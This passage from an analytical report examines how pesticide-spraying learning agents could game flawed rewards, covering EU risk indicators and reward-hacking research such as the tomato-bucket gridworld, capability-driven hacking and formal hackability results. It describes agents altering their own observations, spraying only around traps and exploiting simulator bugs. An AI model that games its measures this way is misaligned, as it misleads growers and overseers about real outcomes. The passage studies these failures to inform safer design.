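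The European Court of Auditors' *Sustainable use of plant protection products* (2020) examined HRI 1 soon after its launch. The indicator had fallen by 20% between 2011 and 2017, although total sales had stayed fairly stable. The auditors traced the fall mainly to lower sales of unapproved substances, whose weight of 64 magnified the effect. They also objected that the indicator ignores how, where and when farmers use the products, and concluded that it does not show how far the EU has achieved sustainable use.

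Changes in the weights also alter the indicator for past years. Miljøstyrelsen's *Udviklingen i pesticidforbruget i Danmark målt med EU’s harmoniserede pesticidindikatorer (HRI) 2011-2024* (2026), a report by the Danish environmental protection agency, explains that when a substance loses its approval, its new weight applies to all its sales back to 2011. Suppose farmers buy 100 tonnes a year of a substance with a weight of 16. Regulators then ban it, which raises its weight to 64, and farmers instead buy 100 tonnes of a standard substance with a weight of 8. With the original weights, the indicator falls from 1,600 to 800, or by half. After the recalculation, it falls from 6,400 to 800, or by 87.5%, for the same purchases.

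The German Environment Agency's *Towards sustainable plant protection* (2022) proposes a weight of 16 for unapproved substances, on the grounds that they are about as hazardous as the candidates for substitution. This weight would remove the extra fall in this example. Its main recommendation is to divide sales by the average application rate, which would count treatments instead of kilograms and so remove the advantage of low-dose products.

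In its reply to the European Court of Auditors, the European Commission defended the weight of 64 as a deliberate policy choice. It argued that substances lose approval because scientists have identified a risk to health or the environment, so ending their use objectively reduces risk. That reasoning about risk is reasonable, but how much the risk falls depends on what farmers use instead, and a weight chosen for policy reasons can't measure that.

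HRI 1 is still in use, and France has made it the main indicator of its national strategy since February 2024, according to the Ministère de l'Agriculture. In July 2025, the Commission announced that the use and risk of chemical pesticides had fallen by 58% between 2015–2017 and 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission welcomes progress towards pesticide reduction targets* (2025). By that measure, which uses the same hazard groups as HRI 1, the EU had already met its 2030 target of a 50% cut. Using estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, DW puts the fall in pesticide use since 2015 at only 18%. The two figures cover slightly different periods and measure different things, but the gap is large. Sales then rose again, according to Eurostat's *Sales of pesticides in the EU rebounded by 8% in 2024*. The German Environment Agency had warned that the EU could meet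 a reduction target on paper without any real cut in use.

PAN Europe argues in *Pesticide sales rise in the EU despite Commission claims of decline* that the Commission should not publicise progress on the basis of a flawed indicator. Campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In *Decision concerning complaint 2894/2025/KR against the European Commission* (2025), the Ombudsman declined to open an inquiry, finding that the Commission had given sufficient reasons for its position and was working on improvements. The Commission blamed a lack of data and expects comparable figures on actual use from 2028. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), has tested an indicator that multiplies the amount of each chemical by its toxicity. The test covered 388 pesticides on 9.5 million parcels of French land.

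### Denmark's baseline and its pesticide load

A measure of savings also needs a starting point, which can be wrong. In Denmark, HRI 1 stood at 39 in 2024, which is 61% below the 2011–2013 average. But that average includes 2012, when farmers stocked up ahead of a July 2013 tax based on each pesticide's burden on health and the environment. The indicator rose from 80 in 2011 to 125 in 2012, then fell to 31 in 2014 as farmers used up their stores. Measured from 2011 alone, the fall to 2024 is 51%. The indicator has stayed between 37 and 41 since 2015.

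The hoarding does not explain the whole decline, since Miljøstyrelsen finds broadly the same trend in Denmark's own indicator. But the hoarding does show how an agent rewarded for using less pesticide than it had in an earlier period could raise its later reward by spraying heavily while the designer was measuring the baseline. A fixed baseline from another source would prevent this.

Denmark long tracked treatment frequency before it adopted its current measure, the Pesticide Load Indicator, which multiplies each product's hazard score by the amount farmers use or buy. *Five methodological updates of the Danish Pesticide Load Indicator to support EU-wide* (Vandevoorde, Kudsk and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score combines 15 measurements of human health risk, toxicity to other species, and what happens to the chemical after spraying, such as how long it persists and whether it reaches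 groundwater. The same scores determine the pesticide tax, so more hazardous products cost farmers more.

This is a clear improvement on counting doses, and Vandevoorde and colleagues credit the indicator with more than a decade of successful use. They also identify several weaknesses that an agent could exploit:

- The Danish indicator treats missing data as zero hazard. If nobody has tested a product on earthworms, it scores as harmless to them, and an agent would have a reason to prefer it to a product with a known small risk.
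- Each measurement is divided by the worst value among authorised products. Suppose a product is half as toxic to bees as the worst one on the market, so it scores 0.5. If regulators ban the worst product and recalculate, the same product could score 1.
- The score leaves out the weather, the spraying equipment and any buffer zone beside a stream. An agent would have the same load whether it sprayed on a still day or in a strong wind.

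The British version shows how much the weighting matters. When researchers combined its measurements into one number for a decade of spraying on arable crops, persistence and the other measurements of what happens to a chemical after spraying made up more than 98% of the total, and toxicity made up less than 2%. An agent rewarded for lowering this total could double the toxicity to every species, cut the rest by 3%, and still improve its score slightly (98 × 0.97 + 2 × 2 ≈ 99, down from 100). The researchers could not solve the problem and gave up on a single number.

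For taxes, Vandevoorde and colleagues propose replacing missing values with high ones, which would also give manufacturers a reason to run the missing tests. But some natural substances lack data because nobody considered them dangerous enough to test, and they would score as hazardous under this proposal. The substituted values account for 38% of the hazard score of Bordeaux mixture, an old copper-based fungicide.

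The indicator is due for revision under Denmark's current pesticide plan. In March 2023, Denmark changed its pesticide tax to make the most harmful products relatively more expensive. It has also used bans. According to Miljøstyrelsen, it withdrew 33 products in 2025 and 2026 whose ingredients can form TFA, a long-lasting pollutant. The agency does not yet know which products or crops farmers will switch to. *Appreciation of Harmonised Risk Indicator proposals* (Kruijne and Wipfler, 2023) compares the replacements for HRI 1 proposed by Belgium and Denmark.

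### Batteries, tanks and short seasons

An agent can also underspray when its reward penalizes pesticide use by the right amount, because treating a square uses time and power as well as pesticide. Suppose treating a square in HAM-PPO would add 14 to the reward. If the robot could collect 20 elsewhere in the five steps it takes to treat the square, it should drive past. Skipping the square makes the best use of one battery charge, but a farmer might prefer to recharge the robot and send it back. The robot cannot learn to do this, because the simulated run ends when the battery runs out.

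The size of the battery therefore partly determines how much of an outbreak goes untreated. Khosravi and colleagues divided the 230-step battery for lightly infested fields into 125 steps for treating an average of 25 squares, 55 for driving and 50 as a reserve. Treating 40 infested squares would take 200 steps and leave 30 for driving, 25 fewer than they allowed. A battery sized for an average outbreak can run out in a severe one, when untreated squares matter most.

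The same limit probably explains why even spraying everything recovered only 87% of the infested squares in the most heavily infested fields. The battery lasted 520 steps there, and driving onto a square and treating it took six, so the robot could cover about 87 of the 100 squares. The learned policy did much worse with the same battery, probably because the team had tuned it on lightly infested fields. The policy also used less pesticide than the robot that sprayed everything, so it would have looked like a success if judged by pesticide saved.

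A limited tank can have a similar effect. In HAM-PPO, a run also ends when the pesticide budget runs out, so a robot that used its last dose would give up any further rewards for visiting infested squares. Depending on how the code calculates those rewards, the robot might do better to keep the dose and carry on driving. This is an inference from the rules, and the paper does not report such behaviour. Letting the run continue after the tank is empty would not fully solve the problem, because a robot might still save its last doses for squares it never reaches.

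The length of a training run matters because the reward deducts the cost of pesticide immediately, while much of the crop damage appears at harvest. Suppose a designer sped up training in AgGym by stopping each run at day 60, soon after infections begin, and counted only the losses up to then. The reward would include the full cost of a treatment but little of its benefit, so the agent could learn to let the run end without spraying. AgGym avoids this by simulating the whole season. Even a full season, however, excludes weed seeds that sprout the following year and fungal toxins that develop in stored grain.

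Heavy discounting can have the same effect without a cut-off. If a treatment costs 1 today and saves 15 at a harvest 100 daily decisions away, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 sprays, but one with a factor of 0.9 does not.

Missed patches are harder to notice because they look like pesticide savings. On a field with 25 infested squares out of 100, a machine that follows a camera with a 15% error rate sprays 32.5 squares on average and leaves 3.75 infested ones untreated. A designer who wants to save pesticide could make the camera stricter, so that it flags only 5% of healthy squares but misses 40% of infested ones. Spraying then falls by 42%, to 18.75 squares, while untreated infested squares rise from 3.75 to 10.

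With the stricter camera, the machine sprays 13.75 fewer squares, of which 7.5 are healthy and 6.25 need treatment. The spray log doesn't show which of these squares need treatment, so someone has to inspect the unsprayed ground to find out.

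## Measures of crop health that an agent can raise without a healthier crop

Inspecting unsprayed ground by hand is slow, and nobody knows the yield until harvest. For faster feedback, a designer can reward the agent for a measure of crop health from a satellite, camera or trap during the season. These measures usually track crop health, but they also respond to other things, some of which the agent controls.

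### What stands in for health

A common measure of greenness is the normalised difference vegetation index, or NDVI. Healthy leaves absorb most red light, which they use for photosynthesis, and reflect much of the near-infrared light just beyond it. The index compares the two:

NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

NIR and red are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. In an invented but plausible example, a full canopy that reflects 50% of near-infrared and 5% of red scores 45/55, or 0.82. Bare soil that reflects 25% of near-infrared and 20% of red scores 5/45, or 0.11.

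Khosravi and colleagues used NDVI to check how well their AgGym simulator reproduces the spread of a pest. They worked from satellite images of an Iowa alfalfa field that fall armyworms (leaf-eating caterpillars) had attacked in 2021, and treated every area with an NDVI below 0.7 as infested. They started the simulation from those areas and judged largely by eye that the simulated spread resembled the real one. AgGym's agent receives no reward for NDVI, so training does not push it to raise the index without improving the crop.

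A reading below 0.7 can have many causes besides caterpillars. If a quarter of the ground in the example above is bare soil, a healthy crop scores 0.67. Growers also mow alfalfa several times a year, which removes most of the green leaf at once.

Age lowers the index too, because leaves lose their green colour as a crop ripens. Disease has a similar effect. Singh, Dey and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual-platform screening of stripe rust resistance in advanced wheat breeding lines* that NDVI generally declined in wheat they had infected with stripe rust, a fungal disease, compared with wheat they had protected with fungicide. A low reading late in the season could therefore mean rust, ripening or both. An agent that kept a fixed threshold of 0.7 all season could class healthy, ripening wheat as infested.

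The index can also miss real damage. In a dense canopy, it is close to its maximum and responds little to further changes in leaf area, as *Genetic Yield Gains and Changes in Morphophysiological-Related Traits of Winter Wheat* explains. A pest could therefore eat a lot of leaf before the reading changed.

A camera close to the plants can score disease more directly, by measuring how much of each leaf is discoloured, but leaves also yellow as they age. In the wheat trial in *Combining High-Resolution Imaging, Deep Learning, and Dynamic Modeling*, an epidemic of leaf blotch and the crop's natural yellowing overlapped almost completely in time, which made their effects hard to separate. For insects, growers often count the catch in a few traps and assume that the rest of the field is similar. In a simulator, the designer can use yield itself as the reward, but only the yield of a simulated crop.

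### Greener leaves without a better harvest

An agent can raise a greenness score by changing the plants without making the crop more valuable. The usual example is strobilurins, a widely used group of fungicides that can keep leaves green for longer as well as kill fungi.

The evidence for this greening effect is fairly good. *How Foliar Fungal Diseases Affect Nitrogen Dynamics, Milling, and End-Use Quality*, a review of research on wheat, describes a study in which a mixture of a strobilurin and a triazole (another type of fungicide) delayed canopy ageing. An enzyme that protects leaves from damaging forms of oxygen was more active in the treated plants. Another study found that such treatments reduced ethylene, a plant hormone that speeds up ageing. Some of these results come from mixtures, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the strobilurin.

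The extra greenness may still have some value, because a leaf that stays green can keep feeding the grain. *The Interaction of Fungicide and Nitrogen for Aboveground Biomass* reports that wheat whose leaves stayed green longer also tended to yield more. *Enhancing Corn (Zea mays L.) Productivity under Varying Water Regimes* cites a study in which a strobilurin and a triazole delayed ageing in winter wheat and raised its yield. Some other fungicides have improved photosynthesis and yield even in disease-free wheat.

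*Foliar fungi-imposed costs to plant productivity moderate shifts in composition* reports a field experiment in which fungicide on the leaves raised NDVI over the season by 5.7% and the weight of plants above ground by 59.1%, but made no significant difference to the number of seeds per head or their weight. The plots with the largest gains in NDVI did not reliably have the largest gains in plant weight. An agent rewarded for NDVI would have received more reward by spraying these plots. The spraying would have benefited a farmer who sold the plants as hay, but not measurably one who sold the seed.

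A greener crop can be a real success, but the reward is flawed because it increases with greening even when there is no disease to treat or the grain does not benefit.

Weeds provide a clearer case, because they are green as well. In the earlier example, a healthy crop with a quarter of the ground bare scored 0.67. If weeds as green as the crop filled the gaps, the score would rise to 0.82. An agent that controlled herbicide and received a reward for NDVI would lose 0.15 by killing them, so it could learn to leave them alone. The same measure can therefore produce overspraying with fungicide and underspraying with herbicide. (The weed example is an analysis of the formula, not observed behaviour.)

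### Spraying around the traps

An agent can also change what the sensor detects without changing the crop. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives an early demonstration in a small simulated garden, where an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that *look* watered to the agent, and a score hidden from the agent counts those that really are.

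One square of the garden contains a bucket. When the agent steps onto that square, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward by altering their own observations but scored poorly on the hidden measure.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, because nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the bucket from a sprinkler that waters the whole garden at once. They also point out that a faulty reward does not correct itself, since an agent that has found the bucket loses reward if it stops using it. By contrast, handling bad weather poorly lowers the agent's reward, which gives it a reason to improve.

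An agent rewarded for empty insect traps could earn more by spraying only around the traps than by treating the whole infestation. Suppose a field has 100 squares, 25 of them infested, and four traps. Spraying a square subtracts 1 from the reward, and each trap that stays empty adds 10. If treating all the infested squares empties the traps, the agent earns 40 − 25 = 15. If it sprays only the four squares around the traps, it earns 40 − 4 = 36 and leaves most of the infestation untreated. The agent can learn to do this without understanding what a trap is, as long as the traps stay in the same places long enough for repeated spraying there to bring a higher reward.

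This invented example assumes that few insects fly in from neighbouring squares. A possible remedy is to pick the inspection squares at random *after* the agent has sprayed, so that spraying any particular four brings no advantage.

A mobile robot can also choose where its sensor goes. If its reward depends on the average infection in the squares it passes, it can raise its score by driving through the healthy end of the field. Training can also teach an agent to exploit camera errors that arise independently of the reward. For example, if a camera misses leaf spots in poor light, the agent may learn to inspect at dusk.

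### Exploiting an error in the simulator

An agent trained in a simulator learns whatever earns reward there, including behavior that works only because the simulator is wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded agents in the video game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it met no enemies and kept earning reward as the game clock ran on.

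An agent could use an assumption in AgGym in a similar way. AgGym calculates a square's chance of infection by multiplying the average risk from its neighbours by a factor λ. This factor is 1 for a square with no history of spraying or disease, lower for a sprayed square, and normally lower still for one that has caught the disease and recovered. The published formula has no term that returns λ to 1 as the chemical wears off.

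A fungicide typically protects a leaf for a few weeks and does little for leaves that grow afterwards. If a user extended AgGym so that spray also reached healthy squares, a single treatment on day 1 would still work when infections began around day 50 and would last until harvest. The agent could learn to spray the whole field at planting, which would appear very effective in the simulator but do almost nothing for a real crop.

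The existing version gives the agent a smaller opportunity of this kind. Its spray reaches only infected squares, but those squares become harder to reinfect once they recover. An agent might let a mild infection spread a little before curing it, so that more squares gain this resistance. Khosravi and colleagues report no such behaviour, and each extra infected square adds to the cost of chemicals, so the strategy may not be worthwhile.

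The agent lost no yield on any of the seven Iowa farms, possibly because it detected and sprayed every infection perfectly. But a result that good is a reason to check the model for errors before crediting the agent.

### When can a proxy be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J(π) for the average return that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

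J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and training on it cannot lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms. The same numbers apply to an agent that treats three infested orchard blocks, A, B and C, where treating each block is worth 1 to the grower. Suppose the only trap is in block A, so the proxy is 1 for treating A and 0 for treating B or C. The proxy then ranks treating A alone above treating both B and C, even though treating both is worth 2 to the grower and treating A is worth 1, so this proxy is hackable.

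With traps now in A and B, treating C adds nothing to the score. The proxy is still unhackable if the agent can only treat a block or leave it, because no choice with a higher score has a lower true value.

That safety disappears if the agent can act with some probability, as most learning agents do. Compare these two policies:

| Policy | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Treat A half the time, never B or C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
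| Treat A 40% of the time, never B, always C | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although the second is worth nearly three times as much. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When an agent can choose from all policies, including those that randomize their actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it is constant and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. The same result holds when the choice is limited to policies that come close to the best possible score.

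The theorem has an exception for finite lists of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor an exact copy of the true ranking. A grower who lets software choose among ten fixed spraying programmes is therefore safer than one who lets it invent its own, provided somebody checks that the proxy suits those ten.

A measure is "hackable" if some change in the agent's behavior would improve the measure while doing harm. Training may not find that change, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Experiments are needed to find out how often hacking happens.

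### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues ran such experiments on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and Riverraid. With five of the rewards, the agents' true reward fell as they became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell suddenly, as the agents' behaviour changed sharply at a certain level of capability.

In one traffic simulation, the true aim was to shorten journeys, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge smoothly from a side road onto the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road, leaving the passengers to wait indefinitely. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down.

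Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. They also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. With finer control in the traffic simulation, the proxy stayed about the same while the true reward fell. If this carries over to farming, upgrading a sprayer from whole-boom control to individual nozzles could make a bad reward more harmful, since the agent could treat only the ground around a trap.

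Greater capability did not always make results worse. In Riverraid, the larger agents mostly flew better, survived longer and also scored higher on the true measure. The experiments included rewards that the researchers had deliberately made faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

The sudden falls are probably the most worrying finding for spraying, because a small trial agent could treat the field sensibly while a larger one with the same reward could learn a quite different policy. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, with less than a 60% chance of giving a randomly chosen bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

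### Why a good record is not enough

Pan and colleagues found that agents hacked several rewards that had a clear positive correlation with the true reward. Years of good harvests from green fields are therefore only limited evidence that NDVI is safe to use as a reward.

Suppose greenness is the sum of the crop's health and the effect of other factors on leaf colour. In past records, health has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 between fields, and the combined effect of the other factors has a standard deviation of 3. If the two are independent, the correlation between greenness and health is 10/√(10² + 3²), or about 0.96, so greenness looks like an excellent proxy for health.

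Suppose an agent discovers that weekly fungicide adds 20 points of greenness without improving health. That increase is nearly seven standard deviations of the variation in greenness from causes other than health, far outside anything in the records. The correlation of 0.96 was accurate for fields where growers sprayed for ordinary reasons, but it doesn't show how greenness relates to health when an agent sprays to make leaves green.

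Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned this observation into a definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a *base policy*, such as current practice. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. This definition is less strict than Skalse's, since an agent that is imperfect but still beats current practice is not hacking.

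They also prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) term measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the agent often does things the base policy rarely did.

With r = 0.96 and a proxy gain of 1, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.46 for a modest departure from the base policy (χ² = 4). At χ² = 25, the guaranteed minimum falls to about −0.42, so the crop could be worse off despite the better score. If the agent does something the base policy never did, such as spraying only around the traps, the theorem gives no guarantee.

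Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. They tested this on simulated tasks, including a version of the tomato garden. The figures are true rewards, and higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
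| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In each of the first four tests, optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty made it do better. A fifth test, on a language model, followed the same pattern. However, these results use the best penalty strength, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward has to estimate.

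A penalty that compares only the actions of two policies can miss a harmful difference between them. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A spraying agent that always waited one more day could look equally harmless until the outbreak was out of control. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results when they compared the situations that the policies led to as well as the actions.

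In the pandemic row, staying close to the base policy avoided the disaster but captured only about a tenth of the possible improvement. A spraying agent that must stay close to conventional practice would also tend to inherit that practice's faults, including any overspraying.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tried to strengthen these guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy reward itself. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy, which rules out hacking in Laidlaw's sense.

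In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate, for each policy, the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. They then train the agent to maximize reward in that worst case. Across five environments, their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with Laidlaw's method.

One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer has listed, then finds the weights under which the policy would score worst. For a sprayer, this might show that a policy would score very badly if late-season greenness had no value. It could reveal a problem with spray drift only if drift was one of the listed features.

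In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces the reward for an action when several estimates of its value disagree or when the people scoring it disagree. This cut hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in simulated tests with simulated scorers. The method depends on rewards being most likely to be wrong where there is disagreement.

None of this work involved a farm. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, including systems that gamed their training signal or broke the intended limits of a simulator. They conclude that using large models trained on internet data has not removed these failures and can make them worse.

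### Does combining several measures solve it?

Rewarding greenness, trap counts and camera scores together helps, because an agent would find it harder to fake all three than to fake one. How much it helps depends on how the designer combines them. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Greenness | Traps | Camera | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat infested squares | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
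| Spray around traps, add late fungicide | 9 | 10 | 6 | 25 | 6 |
| Spray the whole field every week | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 9 |

A sum of measures is still a single reward, so Skalse's theorem applies to it. Here the agent loses two points on the camera score but gains more than two on the other measures, so the trick earns a higher total than real treatment. Using the lowest score instead removes this advantage, because an excellent trap count can no longer make up for visible disease.

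Both methods rank weekly spraying of the whole field first, because it keeps the leaves green, the traps empty and the camera images free of leaf spots. These readings are accurate, but all three measure only the absence of pests and diseases, not the expense or harm of removing them. Adding a fourth measure of the same kind would not change the ranking. Combining health measures is therefore a reasonable defence against tampering with one sensor, but it does little to prevent overspraying.

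Measures can also share an error. Natural ageing lowers NDVI and increases the amount of yellow leaf in camera images, so both measures can wrongly indicate that a healthy, ripening crop is sick. Singha's method would not help here, because it reduces the reward only where the measures disagree.

Several measures are more useful when someone compares them. Leike and colleagues describe earlier research showing that an agent with several sources of information about its reward can detect and discard corrupted ones. If the traps are empty while the cameras show fresh damage, a person should inspect the crop. It is safer to keep at least one measure out of the reward, such as a hand count on randomly chosen plants, so that training gives the agent no reason to influence it. This protection weakens if a designer uses the measure to choose between agents, because training fifty agents and keeping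 the one with the best hand count also optimises the hand count.

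## Costs that arrive in later seasons: pest resurgence and resistance

An agent can spray badly even when its reward includes every relevant effect of spraying, if the reward covers too short a period. Two harmful effects tend to appear late. Pests can come back in greater numbers after a spray kills the insects that eat them, which is called *resurgence*. Pests that survive a spray can also pass on resistance to their offspring.

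### How far ahead the agent looks

Suppose that spraying saves 10 this season and causes an extra loss of 15 next season, and that the reward counts both accurately. An agent that makes one decision a season values spraying at 10 − 15γ, where γ is the discount factor, so it sprays if γ is below 2/3. With the same reward, an agent sprays at γ = 0.5, where spraying is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, but not at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 10 − 13.5 = −3.5.

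Most agents decide every day or every week, so a designer has to convert the seasonal discount factor to match. An agent that decides daily needs a discount factor of about 0.9997 to give next year's loss 90% of its weight. At 0.99, the loss of 15 shrinks to about 0.4 and the agent sprays. Designers may still avoid values very close to 1 because the return then depends on many more chance events, which makes learning slower.

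The length of an *episode*, one of the many start-to-finish simulation runs in training, matters even more. If the episode ends at harvest, the return excludes next season's loss, so the agent sprays regardless of its discount factor. AgGym, the simulator from Khosravi and colleagues, has this limit because it covers a single season.

In *Optimal Spraying in Biological Control of Pests*, Silva, Torres and Venturino (2017) calculated the best spraying schedule for a simulated vineyard where spiders eat the pests. Their method gives no value to the populations left on the last day. When the plan covered 50 days and insecticide was free, pest numbers climbed from 2.2 to about 6 near the end. When it covered 150 days, they stayed around 2 for almost 100 days. The fixed end date is probably part of the reason, since pests that multiply in the last few days add little to the total.

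The longer plan also sprayed at the maximum rate for more than 50 days without a break, because it still assigned no cost to insecticide. When Silva and colleagues added that cost to a 50-day plan, spraying never exceeded 40% of the maximum and fell almost to zero after day 20. A longer horizon therefore doesn't remove the need to include the cost of insecticide.

One remedy is to simulate several seasons in a row, but this works only if the discount factor is also raised. With 115 daily decisions a season and γ = 0.99, a loss ten seasons away keeps about 0.001% of its weight. Another remedy is to end each episode at harvest with a final reward based on the condition of the field, such as a deduction for resistant weeds. This requires an estimate of the future losses from those weeds, and if the estimate is poor, the final reward becomes another faulty proxy.

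American maize and soybean growers face this choice with glyphosate, the herbicide in Roundup. *The Economics of Glyphosate Resistance Management in Corn and Soybean Production* (Livingston, Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues, 2015) simulated 20 years of weed control under two strategies, one maximising each season's return and the other maximising long-run returns. The long-run strategy used glyphosate in fewer years, often combined it with other herbicides and avoided it in consecutive seasons. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, managing resistance lowers returns in the first year and raises them afterwards, and the cumulative return overtakes the short-run strategy's after about two years. An agent trained on single seasons would therefore learn the worse strategy, although it would need to look only a few seasons ahead to find the better one.

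### Why killing pests can produce more of them

Resurgence follows from a simple model of predators and prey. Let x be the number of pests and y the number of predators, such as ladybirds:

dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = kxy − my

Pests multiply at rate r, and predators eat them at a rate set by a. Each pest eaten helps produce new predators at a rate set by k, and predators die at rate m. The two populations rise and fall in cycles.

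Dividing the second equation by y gives the predators' growth rate per head, kx − m. Over a full cycle, the predator population returns to its starting size, so this rate must average zero. The average number of pests is therefore m/k. The same step with the first equation gives an average of r/a predators.

Now add a spray that kills both species at rate e. Pests multiply at r − e instead of r, and predators die at m + e instead of m. The new averages are

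pests = (m + e)/k

predators = (r − e)/a

With m = 0.5, k = 0.01 and e = 0.1, the average number of pests *rises* from 50 to 60. If r = 1 and a = 0.02 as well, the average number of predators falls from 50 to 45.

| Average number | No spray | Spray kills both | Spray kills only pests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pests | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Predators | 50 | 45 | 45 |

In the last column, a perfectly selective spray leaves the average number of pests unchanged, because that average depends only on the predators' birth and death rates. The spray just leaves less food for the predators.

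This result is called the *Volterra principle*, after the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (Räz, 2017) recounts that Volterra was trying to explain why predatory fish became relatively more common in the Adriatic when the First World War reduced fishing, and less common when fishing resumed. Fishing removed both predators and prey, as a broad insecticide does.

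The model is very crude. Only predation limits pest numbers, the predators never get full, and small changes to the equations can change the model's behaviour. Räz notes that many mathematical biologists do not consider it realistic. But the principle doesn't depend on all of these simplifications. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) shows that it holds in several kinds of model, including simulations of individual animals, and Räz proved it for a broader class of equations. Critics of this approach reply that agreement among unrealistic models does not show that real populations behave the same way.

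The principle also concerns averages over whole cycles, while a spray reduces pests at once. To study effects within one growing season, Janssen and van Rijn (2021), in *Pesticides do not significantly reduce arthropod pest densities*, simulated 100 days, or five pest generations, using figures for thrips and the mites that eat them. In one simulation, a spray every two weeks killed predators at half the rate it killed pests. Spraying lowered average pest numbers over the first 33 to 39 days (1.65 to 1.95 generations) but raised the average over any longer period.

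An agent trained on 30-day episodes in that simulation would therefore find that spraying works. It would also meet each new outbreak as a fresh reason to spray, although its own earlier treatment had helped to cause it. Over the full season, the same reward would favour leaving the predators alone. (This is an analysis of the simulation, which did not include a learning agent.)

Very heavy spraying, however, held pests below the unsprayed level even though it wiped out the predators. An agent rewarded only for low pest numbers could therefore settle on constant heavy spraying. Cutting back slightly would raise pest numbers, because pests would recover before the predators did, so an agent that learns by small changes might never discover that not spraying also controls pests.

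### Resurgence in real fields

Resurgence is the best-documented indirect effect of insecticides, according to *Indirect Effect of Pesticides on Insects and Other Arthropods*. In one of its examples, California growers sprayed citrus trees with DDT to kill red scale, a sap-sucking insect, and also eliminated a wasp that had controlled the scale.

Janssen and van Rijn looked for the effect in published field experiments. Of the 444 publications they examined, 25 tracked pests for at least two generations with and without pesticide, covering 33 pest species. Pesticides had no significant overall effect on pest numbers where the experimenters had seen natural enemies in the field, which was true of about 70% of the data. They reduced pests significantly where nobody had reported natural enemies.

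These results are weaker than the models predicted, since pests did not increase overall. Janssen and van Rijn suggest that predators could return quickly because treated plots were often small and close to untreated ones. In some fields the predators may also have been too few or too ineffective to affect pest numbers. The lack of a significant effect does not prove that the sprays did nothing. The analysis also measured pest numbers rather than yield, so a spray that protects a crop during one vulnerable week could still be worthwhile.

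Spraying only above a pest threshold did not prevent pest resurgence. In experiments that reported pest numbers over time, threshold spraying with natural enemies present led to significantly more pests. In those that reported seasonal averages, it made no significant difference. An economic threshold based only on pest numbers has the same weakness as a short-sighted agent because it leaves out predators. A better training simulator would track predators, and the agent would also need to observe them.

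### How spraying selects for resistance

Resurgence can end within a season, but resistance builds up over years. A large pest population usually already includes a few individuals with a gene that helps them survive a given chemical. Spraying kills most of the others, so the next generation is more likely to carry the gene.

Suppose about one insect in 10,000 is fully resistant and passes the trait to its offspring, and each spraying kills 90% of the susceptible insects. Each spraying then multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible insects by ten.

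| Spraying | Resistant insects beforehand | Share of all insects killed |
|---|---|---|
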